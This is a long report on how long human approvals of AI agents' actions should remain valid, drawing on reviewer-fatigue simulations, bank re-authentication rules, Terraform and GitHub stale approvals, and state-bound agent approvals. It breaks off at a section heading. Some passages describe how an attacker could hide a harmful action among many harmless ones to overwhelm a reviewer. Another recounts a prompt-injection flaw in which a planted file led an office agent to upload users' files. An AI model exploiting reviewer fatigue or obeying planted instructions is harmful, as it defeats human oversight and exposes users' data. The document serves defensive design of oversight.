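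More frequent requests about other matters can also make that one review worse. Under the steeper of the two invented curves, the person stops 94% of harmful deletions when they receive one request every four hours, but only 6% at four per hour. Suppose this person also renews a standing approval, with the same numbers as before except that requests cost nothing. Suppose too that once every 200 hours the agent proposes a harmful deletion that would cost $2,000. The best renewal period then rises from 1.4 hours to about 2.8, because more frequent renewals make the person less likely to stop the deletion.

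### A simulation with a tiring reviewer

In June 2026, the independent researcher Emre Turan published a simulation of this trade-off in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. The simulation varies the share of actions that go to a person rather than how long approvals last, but both affect the number of requests in the same way.

Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A guard made of fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen score went ahead automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer. Written as a catch rate, the reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

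*q*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, catches half of the dangerous actions after 50, and never drops below 20%, a level reached after 65. The formula includes no breaks and no recovery.

The table gives the share of dangerous actions that got through, either because the guard allowed them or because the reviewer missed them.

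| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send to the reviewer | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when everything goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending everything to the reviewer was worse than using the best settings, but those settings still involved 80 to 90 reviews, well beyond the reviewer's capacity. The guard was bad at telling safe actions from dangerous ones, so even a tired reviewer often decided better than the guard did. The simulation therefore supports leaving out some requests, but not limiting them to the number a person can answer with full attention.

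The main result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan acknowledges is assumed, not fitted to data from people. Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to Zhang and colleagues, whose reviewers were also simulated. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, but Anthropic found a catch rate of 17% early in a session. When a reviewer starts at 17%, extra requests can lower the catch rate much less.

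The labels are also uncertain, because Turan alone decided which actions counted as dangerous. The three "reviewers" who labeled the same actions to measure agreement were language models playing different roles, and they agreed only moderately. The simulation also suggests that an attacker could hide a harmful action among many harmless ones, and that sending fewer routine actions to the reviewer would make this harder but not impossible.

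### Finding the numbers

A company could estimate the drift rate by checking old approvals and counting how many would have deserved a different answer. Suppose it finds five cases of drift in 480 working hours, or about three months. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from about one in 300 hours to one in 41. Because the best window depends on the square root of the drift rate, the window for a perfect reviewer still falls between about 39 minutes and 1.7 hours, which rules out both five minutes and a full day.

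The catch rate is harder to estimate, because the company usually doesn't know which problems its reviewers missed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that reviewers can be overloaded long before any visible failure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends testing reviewers with planted errors, and also suggests tracking whether they disagree with the agent less often over time. Tracking disagreement takes less work, but reviewers could also disagree less because the agent has improved.

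Planted requests measure the catch rate directly, but they take time. Measuring a rate of about 17% to within five percentage points requires roughly 217 planted requests, or about ten months at one per working day. To learn whether a shorter validity period would backfire, the company would have to repeat the measurement at a different frequency of requests, with a reviewer whose habits the first round hadn't changed.

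## What happened when other systems changed how often they ask?

Regulators and software companies have changed how often some other systems ask people to renew a permission or log in again. The best-documented change concerns apps that read people's bank accounts. The EU and the UK both at first required customers to log in to their bank again every 90 days. Regulators in both places later decided that this rule was driving customers away, and they chose different remedies.

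### Bank accounts in the EU

Budgeting apps can show a customer's accounts at several banks on one screen, and accounting software can read a company's transactions as they come in, but these services don't move money. EU law required customers to log in with at least two separate proofs of identity each time they viewed an account online, even through an app. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the technical standards, thought this would make the apps unviable. Its standards, in force since 14 September 2019, therefore let banks skip most of these logins if the app read only the balance and recent transactions. The customer still had to log in the first time and at least every 90 days after that.

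The exemption was optional for banks. According to the EBA's *Final Report on Draft RTS amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022), some asked every 90 days, some more often, and some every time. Each bank also counted the days separately, so a customer with accounts at four banks could have to log in 16 times a year, on 16 different days.

The login checked the customer's identity, but the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) wrote that it was also meant "to prompt customers to reassess whether they still wish to consent". Open Banking's *Reducing the negative impact of 90 days re-authentication*, a paper from the body behind the UK's standards for sharing account data, quotes this guidance and gives one provider's figures for the customers it lost. Three trade associations gave the EBA their own figures.

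| Who reported it | Customers lost each time the 90 days ran out |
|---|---|
| One provider, to Open Banking | About 13% |
| First trade association, to the EBA | Up to 50% |
| Second trade association, to the EBA | Typically 20–40% |
| Third trade association, to the EBA | 13–65%, depending on the type of business |

The third association also reported that apps lost nearly all their customers at banks that required a login for every access. The provider in Open Banking's paper said the rule broke about 30% of its customers' connections. It was comparing this with screen scraping, an older method of reading accounts that had no 90-day renewal.

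These figures are better evidence than complaints, but they came from companies that wanted the rule changed, and they count everyone who left, whatever the reason. Some opponents of changing the rule told the EBA that customers were leaving because they no longer wanted the apps. If so, the renewals were working as the FCA intended.

Open Banking proposed counting completed renewals, overdue renewals that the customer had never acted on, and renewals that the customer cancelled after a reminder. This would separate customers who decided to stop from those who may have forgotten, been away or given up on a badly designed login page. The paper acknowledges that there was no specific customer research on the friction of the 90-day renewal.

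The choice of interval depends heavily on why people leave. Suppose 13% of customers leave at each renewal because the request itself drives them away. With four renewals a year, 43% would be gone by the end of the year (1 − 0.87⁴). A 180-day interval, with two renewals, would reduce that to 24%. But if the 13% had already lost interest, a longer interval would mostly let the app keep reading the accounts of people who had forgotten about it.

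Some people also looked for a way around the rule. One respondent told the EBA that some accountants' small-business clients would rather share their bank login details than log in every 90 days themselves. The EBA calls this anecdotal, but users of coding agents do something similar when they tire of prompts and choose "always allow".

### The case for 180 days, and against it

The EBA opened a consultation on 28 October 2021, received 1,278 responses and published its decision on 5 April 2022. The decision doubled the interval to 180 days and made the exemption compulsory for access through an app, so a bank could no longer simply choose to ask more often. A bank can still demand a login at any time if it has documented reasons to suspect fraud.

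Those who wanted to keep the 90-day interval argued that a fraudster who gained access could keep reading the account until the next login. They said fraudsters increasingly use details from accounts to pose as the customer's bank, because a caller who knows about last week's purchases sounds genuine. They also worried that anyone who shared the customer's device could see the accounts.

Supporters of a longer interval replied that the apps saw only limited data, that regulators supervised the companies behind them, and that customers could withdraw consent at any time. Some added that every login gives hackers another chance to steal the customer's security details, so more frequent logins could reduce one kind of fraud but increase another.

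Neither side had good measurements. In its cost-benefit analysis, the EBA predicted an "insignificant increase in risk of fraud" but gave no number. Its own advisory panel, the Banking Stakeholder Group, objected that the EBA had not presented concrete evidence that the change was needed. Other respondents wanted a year or more between renewals, or no renewal at all. The EBA answered that the directive ruled out dropping renewals. It chose 180 days more by policy judgment than by calculation, saying that this struck a good balance between security, innovation and competition.

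The EBA also considered letting customers choose their own interval. It rejected the idea because the law requires objective criteria and customers might choose a period too long for the risk. Designers of agent systems face the same choice when they decide whether to offer "always allow".

The European Commission (2022) put the change into law, and banks had until 25 July 2023 to apply it, according to the consultancy Projective Group.

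### The UK kept the interval and changed the question

The FCA published its own solution in *PS21/19* on 29 November 2021. It let banks stop asking for the repeated login and required the app to confirm the customer's consent instead. The law firm Bird & Bird's summary, *The FCA sets out final rule changes*, describes this as a 90-day "re-consent" requirement. Customers choose "yes" or "no" every 90 days, according to Finextra's *FCA's amendment to the 90 day PSD2 rule comes into effect*.

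The old login confirmed both that the user was the account holder and that they still wanted the app to have access. The UK kept asking about access every 90 days but largely dropped the identity check. The EU kept both checks in one login and required it every 180 days instead of every 90.

One response to the EBA's consultation, *Response to public hearing on the Consultation paper*, argued that a longer interval would not fix the real problem. Customers give consent to the app but have to renew access at the bank, which may compete with the app. Access would also still stop abruptly on a fixed date. The response came from the apps' side of the dispute, but it is right that doubling the interval does not make each renewal easier.

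The UK's version is much easier for customers, which may make it a weaker check. People can answer yes to a simple question without thinking about it, as many do with an agent's approval requests. The app asking the question loses a customer if the answer is no, so it has little reason to make refusal attractive. Two figures would help show whether the new question makes people reconsider: how many say no, and how many of those who say yes could name the app's purpose.

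Finextra's *FCA boosts Open Banking by removing 3-month re-authentication requirement* reports that the FCA also cited one trade association's figure of 20–40% losses. All these figures date from before the rules changed, so they can't show which remedy worked better. A fair comparison would need the three counts Open Banking proposed, taken from similar apps in the EU and the UK, and the amount of fraud in each place.

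The UK government now plans to go further by revoking the current regulations on strong logins so that the FCA can write rules based more on outcomes, according to its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (July 2026). The consultation cites an earlier review, which found that the technical standards had reduced fraud but also created burdensome friction. That finding covers strong logins in general, including those for payments, so it doesn't show how much fraud the 90-day renewal prevented.

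### Screen recording on the Mac

In August 2024, Apple was testing macOS Sequoia, a new version of the Mac's operating system that asked users to confirm every week, and after every restart, that an app could record their screen. There seemed to be no way to grant permission permanently, according to Engadget's *macOS Sequoia may require weekly permissions for screen recording apps*. Apple changed the weekly interval before most of its customers had seen it.

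Many users objected, as did two prominent writers on Apple products. In the sixth test version, Apple changed the interval to a month and stopped prompting after restarts, according to 9to5Mac's *macOS Sequoia will now prompt you monthly (not weekly)*. The new button read "Allow For One Month". Users of the finished version, 15.0, could not grant access for more than a month, according to the University of Michigan help page *New Alerts in MacOS Sequoia Regarding Screensharing or Finding a Local Device*.

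One reasonable argument for such reminders is that a program that records the screen can capture private messages and bank details. The computer's owner may have forgotten that the program has permission, or may never have known if someone else set it up. But one user on Apple's developer forum, in *macOS Sequoia adds weekly permission prompt for screenshot and screen recording apps*, described using six trusted apps that record the screen or sound. Six apps would produce 312 prompts a year if each asked weekly, not counting restarts, and 72 if each asked monthly.

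The evidence here consists of complaints, which show that people disliked the weekly prompt, but not how many approved it without reading it or how many discovered an app they wanted to remove. 9to5Mac and TidBITS's *Apple Reduces Excessive Sequoia Permission Requests, Shifts to Monthly* both describe the change as an apparent response to the criticism, so even Apple's motive is an inference. TidBITS considered even the monthly prompts "unnecessary and bad for security". That may be true, but habituation is a weaker argument against a prompt every few days than against dozens in an afternoon.

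Apple changed the prompt's text as well as how often it appeared. According to TechRadar's *On macOS Sequoia you'll only have to deal with screen recording permission*, the new message said that the app could record "personal or sensitive information". It also said that the app was requesting to "bypass the system private window picker", which one reader on the TidBITS forum didn't understand.

The window picker is a menu in which the user chooses what to share. The University of Michigan's page advises people who want to avoid the prompt to open Google Meet in Apple's Safari browser, where the TidBITS reader describes getting the picker. Choosing a window approves sharing only that window. An agent could likewise show the owner a list of backups and delete only those the owner selects. The owner would have to look at the list, which pressing "allow" doesn't require.

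### How often should people log in?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes guidelines that federal agencies follow and many companies copy. The 2025 edition, SP 800-63B-4, sets time limits on login sessions at three security levels. At the middle level, the previous edition required a new login after 12 hours, or after 30 minutes without activity. The new edition recommends 24 hours, or one hour without activity. At the highest level, the maximum is still 12 hours, and the recommended inactivity limit is 15 minutes. At the lowest level, the recommended session limit is 30 days.

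NIST says the purpose of repeated logins is to confirm that the user hasn't walked away without logging out. This explains the two time limits, since an unattended computer is a risk within minutes, while someone who has been typing all morning is probably still the same person. At the middle level, NIST also allows an easier check, such as a fingerprint, when the shorter limit has passed but the longer one hasn't.

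Microsoft's guidance for its business login service warns that frequent requests for a password can "backfire", because people who get used to entering their password whenever they're prompted may enter it into a fake prompt. Some respondents made the same argument to the EBA, and it fits what happened with push bombing. But Microsoft's guidance offers it as an explanation and doesn't report an experiment with different intervals. The service's default is a rolling window of 90 days, though events such as a password change or a disabled account end the session sooner.

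The `sudo` command, which dates from around 1980, uses a much shorter window. It lets a user of a Unix or Linux computer run another command with an administrator's powers. After the user enters their password, `sudo` doesn't ask for it again for five minutes by default, or 15 minutes on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Each use restarts the timer, so someone who runs a `sudo` command every four minutes could work all day after entering the password once. An administrator can set the limit to zero, so that `sudo` asks every time, or turn off expiry until the computer restarts.

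Within the window, `sudo` doesn't compare the new command with the earlier one. A user can enter a password to install a text editor and, two minutes later, delete a system folder without another prompt. This design is sensible if the danger is a stranger sitting down at the keyboard, but it doesn't protect against a mistake by the authorized user or a program that user has started.

Overslash and the UT Austin slides also use 15 minutes for agents' approvals. Fifteen minutes may suit them, but `sudo`'s timeout isn't evidence for it, because how soon someone leaves their desk is unrelated to how quickly the facts behind an approved action change.

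### Short-lived credentials behind long-lived approvals

Many systems avoid part of the trade-off by separating the person's permission from the credential that software uses to act on it. When someone connects a calendar app to an email account, they usually approve the connection once. The app then receives an access token, a piece of data that works like a temporary key, often for about an hour. It also receives a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without involving the person, so the approval may last for months even though each access token is short-lived.

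An access token's short life limits the damage if the token leaks, for example into a log file. It also lets the service check regularly whether the user has withdrawn permission or left the company. Since renewal doesn't require anyone's attention, engineers can make the interval very short without causing approval fatigue. An agent's harness can renew its own credentials in the same way, so a proposal for shorter expiry should specify whether it means the credential or the person's approval.

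Silent renewal has a serious limit, as a data theft in August 2025 showed. Hundreds of companies had connected Salesloft Drift, a chatbot for sales teams, to their Salesforce customer databases. According to Google's threat intelligence researchers, attackers used stolen tokens to export data from many of those databases between 8 and 18 August, then searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

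Administrators at those companies had already approved the chatbot's connection, and the stolen tokens let the attackers use that approval without tricking anyone into giving a new one. A one-hour limit does little against a thief who also has the refresh token, because the thief can renew access just as the real app does. Salesloft and Salesforce ended the access on 20 August by revoking both kinds of token for the chatbot.

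Asking the administrators more often would probably not have helped much. If each company had renewed its approval every 90 days, only about one in nine would have received a request during the ten days of the attack. Most of those would presumably have said yes, since the chatbot was still working normally. Renewal might have helped companies that had stopped using the chatbot but never disconnected it, which is the kind of forgotten permission the FCA's question is meant to reveal.

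### What carries over to agents?

The bank figures measure how many people stop using a service when they have to renew access, not how carefully the others answer. A customer who has to log in four times a year is unlikely to stop paying attention to the request, but an agent with a 15-minute standing approval asks 32 times a day. European banks' experience is therefore useful evidence that people abandon or work around renewals, but it can't show whether an agent's user would catch a harmful request.

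Companies could easily improve their records by counting refusals and unanswered requests separately. The separate counts would help a company decide whether its approval window is too short or its agent is proposing the wrong things.

The larger difference is in what people are asked to confirm. Logging in confirms who someone is, and answering the UK's 90-day question confirms that they still want a service. Both facts tend to stay the same for long periods. A standing approval that lets an agent read log files is similar, and renewing it every few months may be enough to remove permissions that nobody uses. But approval to delete particular backups depends on facts that can change within hours.

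Payment law already treats these cases differently. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted a new package of payment rules on 29 October 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*. Under the text of the regulation that the European Parliament (2026) published in May, a customer who orders a payment remotely must generally use a strong login tied to a specific amount and payee. A customer's approval of €50 to one shop therefore can't be used to pay €500 to another, however recent the approval is.

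The text also has a rule for repeated transfers that the customer's bank makes at the payee's request. The customer can approve an agreement once, with a strong login, and the bank can then make the payments without asking again. But the agreement must state how often the payments happen, how much they are and, if the amounts can vary, under what circumstances. The owner of the backups could give an agent a similar standing approval, such as permission to delete copies once a week if they are more than 30 days old, but they would also need to require that the latest backup had succeeded.

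## Can an approval end when circumstances change instead of at a set time?

A state-bound approval lapses when a named fact changes, however old the approval is. With a time limit, an approval's age serves as a rough estimate of whether the facts behind it have changed, which is unnecessary if a program can check those facts directly. Programmers have used state-bound approvals for years to control changes to servers and code, and several designs from 2026 apply the idea to AI agents.

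### Two conditions for the backups

When a person grants a state-bound approval, the system records the facts the decision is based on. Just before acting, it checks those facts again. It proceeds if they are still true, and otherwise refuses or asks the person again.

The owner of the backups could approve the 14:00 deletion on two conditions:

1. Today's noon backup finished successfully.
2. The command would delete only files that were on the owner's list.

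| What the system finds at 14:00 | What it does |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | Deletes the files without asking |
| The noon backup failed | Asks again, with the failure in the first line |
| The command would also delete a file that wasn't on the list | Asks again and names the file |
| The backup log is unavailable | Leaves the files alone and reports why |

On a normal day, the owner answers one request. They get a second only when there is something new to read, which avoids the unchanged reminders that doctors learned to dismiss.

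The first condition concerns an event that hadn't happened when the owner approved the deletion, so the system can't just check that nothing has changed. Suppose it cancelled the approval whenever the list of existing backups changed. A successful noon backup adds a file to the list, so the system would cancel the approval on every normal day. If the backup failed without leaving a file, the list would stay the same and the deletion would go ahead.

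### Saved plans in Terraform

Engineers use Terraform to set up servers and networks from a written description. It can save a plan of the changes it would make, so that someone can review them before Terraform carries them out.

Terraform also keeps a record, called the state, of everything it manages. Each new version of the state gets a higher serial number, and a saved plan includes the number that was current when Terraform made the plan. According to an answer in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread kansberry started on the forum of HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, the plan's number must exactly equal the latest one. If the state has a newer version, Terraform rejects the plan.

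This rule can reject a plan for no good reason. In another thread, *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, a user whose plan had expired after a couple of days wanted to know what was different. Someone replied that a colleague might have run a command that edits only Terraform's record and doesn't meaningfully change the servers. Terraform had no direct way to show the difference, so the user would have to make a new plan and compare the two as text. An agent's owner would have the same problem if the agent requested a new approval and said only that the earlier one was stale.

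The rule can also miss changes that matter. The blog post *terraform apply when external change happens* (2021) describes a test in which the writer saved a plan to move a server from size `t2.micro` to `t2.medium`, changed the server to `t2.small` by hand, and then applied the plan. Terraform made it `t2.medium` anyway, because it doesn't check the servers again before applying a saved plan and so hadn't recorded the manual change. This was harmless in the test, but if a colleague had chosen the smaller size for a reason, Terraform would have undone their change.

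Without a saved plan, Terraform checks the servers, makes a new plan and prompts for approval. The person then decides using current information, and Terraform acts immediately after they approve. But someone has to be there when the action is due, which early approval is often meant to avoid.

### Code approvals on GitHub

On GitHub, a website for storing and reviewing code, a programmer proposes a change as a pull request and a reviewer approves it. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an option under which the site records the exact edits at the time of approval. If the edits later change, for example because the programmer adds a commit (a saved batch of edits), the site dismisses the approval and blocks the pull request until someone approves it again.

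The set of edits can change even if the programmer does nothing. GitHub determines it by comparing the new code with the merge base, the last version shared by the programmer's branch and the target branch. According to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), the site has since 2023 also dismissed approvals when the merge base moves after a review, though approvals survive in most cases where the move introduces no new changes.

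Some teams still lose approvals for changes that nobody has altered since the review. Bazarova's *Why are my reviews being dismissed in my Pipeline?*, a help page from the software company Gearset, describes a team that approves several pull requests and merges the first, after which GitHub dismisses the approvals of all the others. This happens when the branch receiving the changes lacks some commits from the project's main branch. The first merge brings those commits in, which moves the merge base for every other pull request. A team with ten pull requests would need 19 approvals instead of ten. Gearset recommends updating the receiving branch after each release, before anyone starts reviewing.

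withgraphite's *dismiss-stale-approvals* (2024), an add-on for GitHub, uses a narrower rule. It compares the old and new versions of a pull request and dismisses approvals only if the edits themselves differ. This should prevent many false alarms, but it can miss a real conflict. Suppose that one pull request deletes a function and another, already approved, uses that function. The second one's edits are the same as before, but merging it now breaks the program.

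GitHub has other settings that can catch such a conflict without the reviewer. A project can require each change to pass its automated tests when combined with the latest code. It can also use a merge queue, which tests each change together with the changes already waiting. The reviewer's approval still covers judgments such as whether the change is a good idea, while software repeats the checks it can do. The same division would suit agents. A program can check again that a backup succeeded, but it can't determine whether the company still wants the old copies.

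### Agent systems that check again

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control program that evaluates an action again after a person approves it. The program first permits, denies or defers each action that an agent proposes, and deferred actions can wait for a person. If the person approves, the program adds the approval to its record of the current situation, which can also include details such as the money spent so far. It then evaluates the action again under its written policy, and the action runs only if the result is "permit". If the program can't reach a decision, it denies the action.

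*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives an example of why this second evaluation is useful. A team has spent 9 credits of its budget when agent A's request goes to a person for review. While A waits, agent B spends more. When the person approves A's request, the second evaluation counts B's spending and blocks the action. If both agents instead rely on the old total of 9, both go ahead and spending reaches 11, which is more than the policy allows.

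Fatmi's program makes its second check after the person approves an action, which works well if the action runs immediately. For the backups, a check at 10:20 would have found nothing wrong, so the harness would have to hold the deletion until 14:00 and check it then, using a policy that mentions the noon backup.

The scope of the second check also matters. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that resubmits the original action after a person approves it, and checks again that the agent is active and still has permission to act on the target. This would stop an agent that had lost its access to the backup disk at noon, but not the deletion after a failed backup, because the agent's permissions would be unchanged.

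EffectMatch, the system in *Beyond Approved Actions*, ties each approval to its source, the current version of the task's data, the version of the agent's plan and an expiry time. The approval fails if any of these no longer matches. Each approval is also valid for only one use. The system marks it as used before acting, so a crash and restart can't lead to a second payment on the same approval.

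EffectMatch also checks the result. In a database, it makes the change provisionally, compares everything that changed with what the approval allows, and saves the change only if the two match. In the paper's example, a command marks an invoice as paid, but an automatic rule in the database also adds a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch undoes both changes. Checking the facts before the command ran would not have revealed the notification.

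The researchers tested EffectMatch on 206 simulated business tasks, running each three times. It saved the right result in all 618 normal runs and never saved a wrong one when they left out or repeated a step. When they turned off the protection that ties an approval to a particular run of a task, all 45 runs that used an approval from a different run went through, compared with none when it was on. In a timing test on 18 tasks, the checks typically added about one millisecond.

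These results are good evidence that the checks work when the approval lists the right things, but weaker evidence about whether people would list them. The researchers wrote out the correct result in advance for 15 tasks, and for the 206-task comparison they used the saved result of an earlier correct run. A busy owner who gets a request at 10:20 has to decide what to list without a correct result to work from.

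### An expiry time that depends on the margin

Some facts are quantities that move gradually toward a limit. For these, a system can estimate how long an approval will last without checking again. Shraga and colleagues propose dividing the distance to the limit by the recent volatility, which is the average size of recent changes:

steps until expiry = distance to the limit ÷ recent volatility

A cap keeps an approval from lasting very long when the quantity has barely moved. The approval expires immediately if the quantity is at or past its limit.

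One of their five simulators models a network of connected devices in which the share of lost messages must not exceed 0.10. If the share is 0.04, the distance to the limit is 0.06. With a volatility of 0.01 per step, the approval lasts six steps. At a share of 0.09, it would last one step. If the volatility doubled to 0.02, an approval given at a share of 0.04 would last three steps.

The system compares this number with the approval's age in steps. In an example from the paper, a system takes 2 seconds to get from observation to action and each step lasts 0.25 seconds, so the approval is eight steps old by the time the system is ready to act. If the approval was good for only six steps, the system falls back on a safer alternative instead of carrying out the action.

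Shraga and colleagues tested the rule on approvals that were correct when given. The table shows the share that had become wrong eight steps later.

| Simulated system | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Network of connected devices | 24.0% | 0% |
| Tuning of a cloud simulator | 24.7% | 0% |
| Self-repairing marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Object detection | 6.8% | 0% |
| Job scheduling | 3.4% | 0.6% |

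These figures are lower than the 5.3% to 48.4% of verdicts that changed in the same study because they leave out actions that went from unacceptable to acceptable. They also count only the approvals that each method let through. A method that rejected nearly everything could score close to 0%, so the table alone can't show that the rule let the right approvals through.

In the device network, the average reward was −960 both without an expiry rule and with the adaptive rule, so the adaptive rule removed the outdated approvals without measurably reducing the reward. With a fixed deadline, the average reward was −1200, which is worse because scores closer to zero are better.

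The test is weak evidence against fixed deadlines in general, because every approval in it was eight steps old when the system tried to use it. A fixed deadline could only accept all of them or reject all of them, and the poor score suggests that it rejected them all. A deadline might do better in a system where some approvals are fresh and others are old.

The distance to the limit seems to matter more than the volatility. A version of the rule that used only distance brought the share of outdated approvals to 0% in all five systems, though it was overcautious in the device network and scored −1050. A version that used only volatility made almost no difference in three of the five. This suggests giving an approval less time when the action leaves a smaller margin. Suppose an agent has approval to pay a $4,000 invoice from an account that must keep at least $1,000. If the account holds $8,000,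 the margin is $3,000, and if the balance typically changes by $1,000 an hour, the approval would last three hours. If the account holds $5,500, the margin is $500 and the approval would last half an hour.

The rule gives only an estimate, because a sudden change can be much larger than recent ones. If the payroll goes out an hour after the approval, the account could fall below its minimum long before the three hours are up. The rule also needs a single measurable quantity, so it wouldn't have helped with the backups. A backup either succeeds or fails, and at 11:00 no number was moving toward failure.

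No people took part in the study. The approvals in the main test came from a fixed formula and were always right when given. In a separate test on the device network, four language models acted as approvers, and 11.5% to 36.8% of their approvals were wrong eight steps later. Some may have been wrong from the start, because the test didn't measure whether they were right when given. The researchers haven't yet tried the expiry rule on approvals from language models.

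They also propose a "freshness contract", which would apply to any approver. Each approval would record the action, the facts behind it, the time of those facts, a rule for when the approval expires or needs another check, and what to do if it expires. The last item needs thought because doing nothing isn't always safe. Doing nothing about a full disk, for example, could make the next backup fail.

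### Facts that nobody listed

Suppose the company's lawyer phones the owner at 13:00 and asks them to keep all the company's old backups for a court case. At 14:00 the noon backup has succeeded and the list of files is the same, so both conditions hold and the agent deletes the files. A second request at 14:00 would probably have reminded the owner of the call. A state-bound approval removes that request, so the owner loses a chance to act on something that only they know.

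An easy way to cancel an approval helps only if the owner remembers the approval. Before a deletion that can't be undone, the system could send the owner a short notice that needs no reply. But the owner may ignore another message, and won't see it if they are away.

The owner may also miss an important condition. Most people don't list everything they take for granted, and someone answering a quick request has little time to try. The agent could suggest conditions, since it has just examined the files and the schedule, but if it overlooked the noon backup in its plan, it will probably leave it out of the conditions too. EffectMatch doesn't let the agent define the approved result, because the system would then be comparing the agent's work with the agent's own account of it. It is safer for the people responsible for a system to write standard conditions for each kind of risky action and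 let the owner add to them.

### Changes after the last check

A fact can also change between the last check and the action. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a test in which one agent session reads a protected file and asks for approval to overwrite it. While the request waits, a second session gets its own approval and saves a newer version. When the first session's approval arrives, the program checks the session's identity and permissions, the file's location and the type of operation, but not the file's version, so it overwrites the newer content. Only one run reached the write, so the test shows that this can happen but not how often.

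Comparing the versions first would have prevented this loss, but another session could still save a change just after the comparison. A database can prevent this by locking the data from the check until the approved change is complete, as EffectMatch does.

An agent that uses an outside service usually can't lock the service's data. Some services accept a condition with a request, such as "change this record only if it is still version 12", and check it themselves. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) mentions a system called AID-Guard that requires services to enforce such conditions. Where a service doesn't support them, a short gap remains between the check and the action. *Matoi* (2026), which includes a trial with GitHub, acknowledges that withdrawing permission on the agent's side can't recall a request that has already gone out.

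For most human approvals, this remaining gap is a minor problem. A check at 14:00 would reduce the backup owner's exposure from 3 hours 40 minutes to perhaps a fraction of a second. The gap matters more when many agents change the same data or when an attacker can choose when the change happens.

### Which changes should end an approval?

A system that watches too many facts will bring back the frequent requests that it was supposed to prevent. Suppose it watches 20 facts, each with an independent 2% chance of changing while an approval waits, and only one of them matters. The chance that at least one changes is

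1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Out of 100 approvals, about 33 are cancelled and sent back to the person, but the relevant fact has changed in only two of those cases. The person soon learns that a cancelled approval is nearly always safe to renew. If the system checked only the relevant fact, it would send back just those two.

The system therefore needs a rule for which changes matter, and the right rule differs from fact to fact. The command, the payee and the contents of a script should usually match exactly what the person approved. A price can fall without harm, so it needs only an upper limit. A list of files to delete can safely get shorter but not longer. The rule for the noon backup should be based on an event.

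*Matoi* distinguishes approvals for one exact configuration from approvals that allow the situation to vary within stated limits. In its design, whoever grants the approval decides how much flexibility to allow, and a system can't later treat an exact approval as a flexible one to avoid requesting another. If the system lacks the evidence it needs about a relevant fact, it doesn't act automatically.

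A company can improve its rules by recording which change cancelled each approval and whether the person then approved the action again. If one kind of change cancelled 200 approvals and people renewed all of them, the rule is probably too strict. But people may have renewed some of them without thinking, so someone should read a sample of the cases before removing the rule.

### Why keep a clock as well?

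Several of these designs also include a time limit. EffectMatch approvals have an expiry time. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes permissions that can carry a validity period and a version number for the information behind the decision, and the system checks them when the action takes effect. HashiCorp's hosted service for Terraform discards a saved plan as soon as the recorded state changes. According to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*, it may also discard plans that nobody confirms "within a few weeks".

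A time limit guards against problems that the conditions miss. The lawyer's phone call isn't on anyone's list of conditions, but with each passing day, something like it is more likely to have happened. A monitoring program can also break unnoticed and keep reporting that nothing has changed. And an approval that nobody has used for months may belong to a task that everyone has forgotten.

Because the conditions catch most ordinary changes, the time limit can be longer than it could be without them. In the earlier example, with one relevant change per 100 hours, a one-hour window kept the risk of an outdated approval to 1%. If the conditions catch nine out of ten relevant changes, the window can be about ten hours at the same risk. The nine out of ten is an assumption, and a company would have to test it by reviewing old approvals and counting the changes its conditions would have missed.

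For the backups, the approval could expire at 18:00 on the same day. The agent could then start late if the servers were still busy at 14:00, but the approval would not carry over to the next day, when there would be another noon backup and someone might already have freed disk space.

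## Can agents ask less often without losing the check?

A state-bound approval avoids a repeat request when nothing relevant has changed. Other methods reduce the number of requests by restricting what the agent can reach, putting more into each question, or letting software answer in the person's place. It is less clear that people answer the remaining requests any better, and an experiment from August 2026 suggests they may not.

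### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer where an agent can work without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, a post from October 2025, describes the one in Claude Code. The operating system lets the agent's shell commands change files only in permitted folders and connect only to approved servers. Claude Code asks the user for permission when a command tries to go further. Anthropic argues that both limits are necessary, because an agent with free network access could send out private keys, and one with free access to files could escape the sandbox.

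In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, so a developer who used to get 50 a day would get eight. Harmful requests could also make up a larger share of those that remain. If one request in 1,000 was harmful before, and harmful requests always try to leave the sandbox, one in 160 would be harmful now. But the post doesn't report whether people answered the remaining requests more carefully.

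A sandbox works like a standing approval, with no end date, for everything inside its limits. This is reasonable for work the user can undo, such as edits to code under version control. A sandbox helps little with the backups, because the agent needs access to the backup disk to clean it up. If the sandbox includes the disk, the agent can delete backups without asking, and otherwise the owner gets the same request as before.

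Sandboxes also have gaps. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, while the agent's file tools and connected services still run directly on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw in Cowork, its agent for office work, whose sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's servers. An attacker could get the agent to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account by planting a file that contained hidden instructions and the account's key. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry any key other than the session's own, and concludes that approving a server means approving everything an agent can do there.

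### Whole plans, checkpoints and batches

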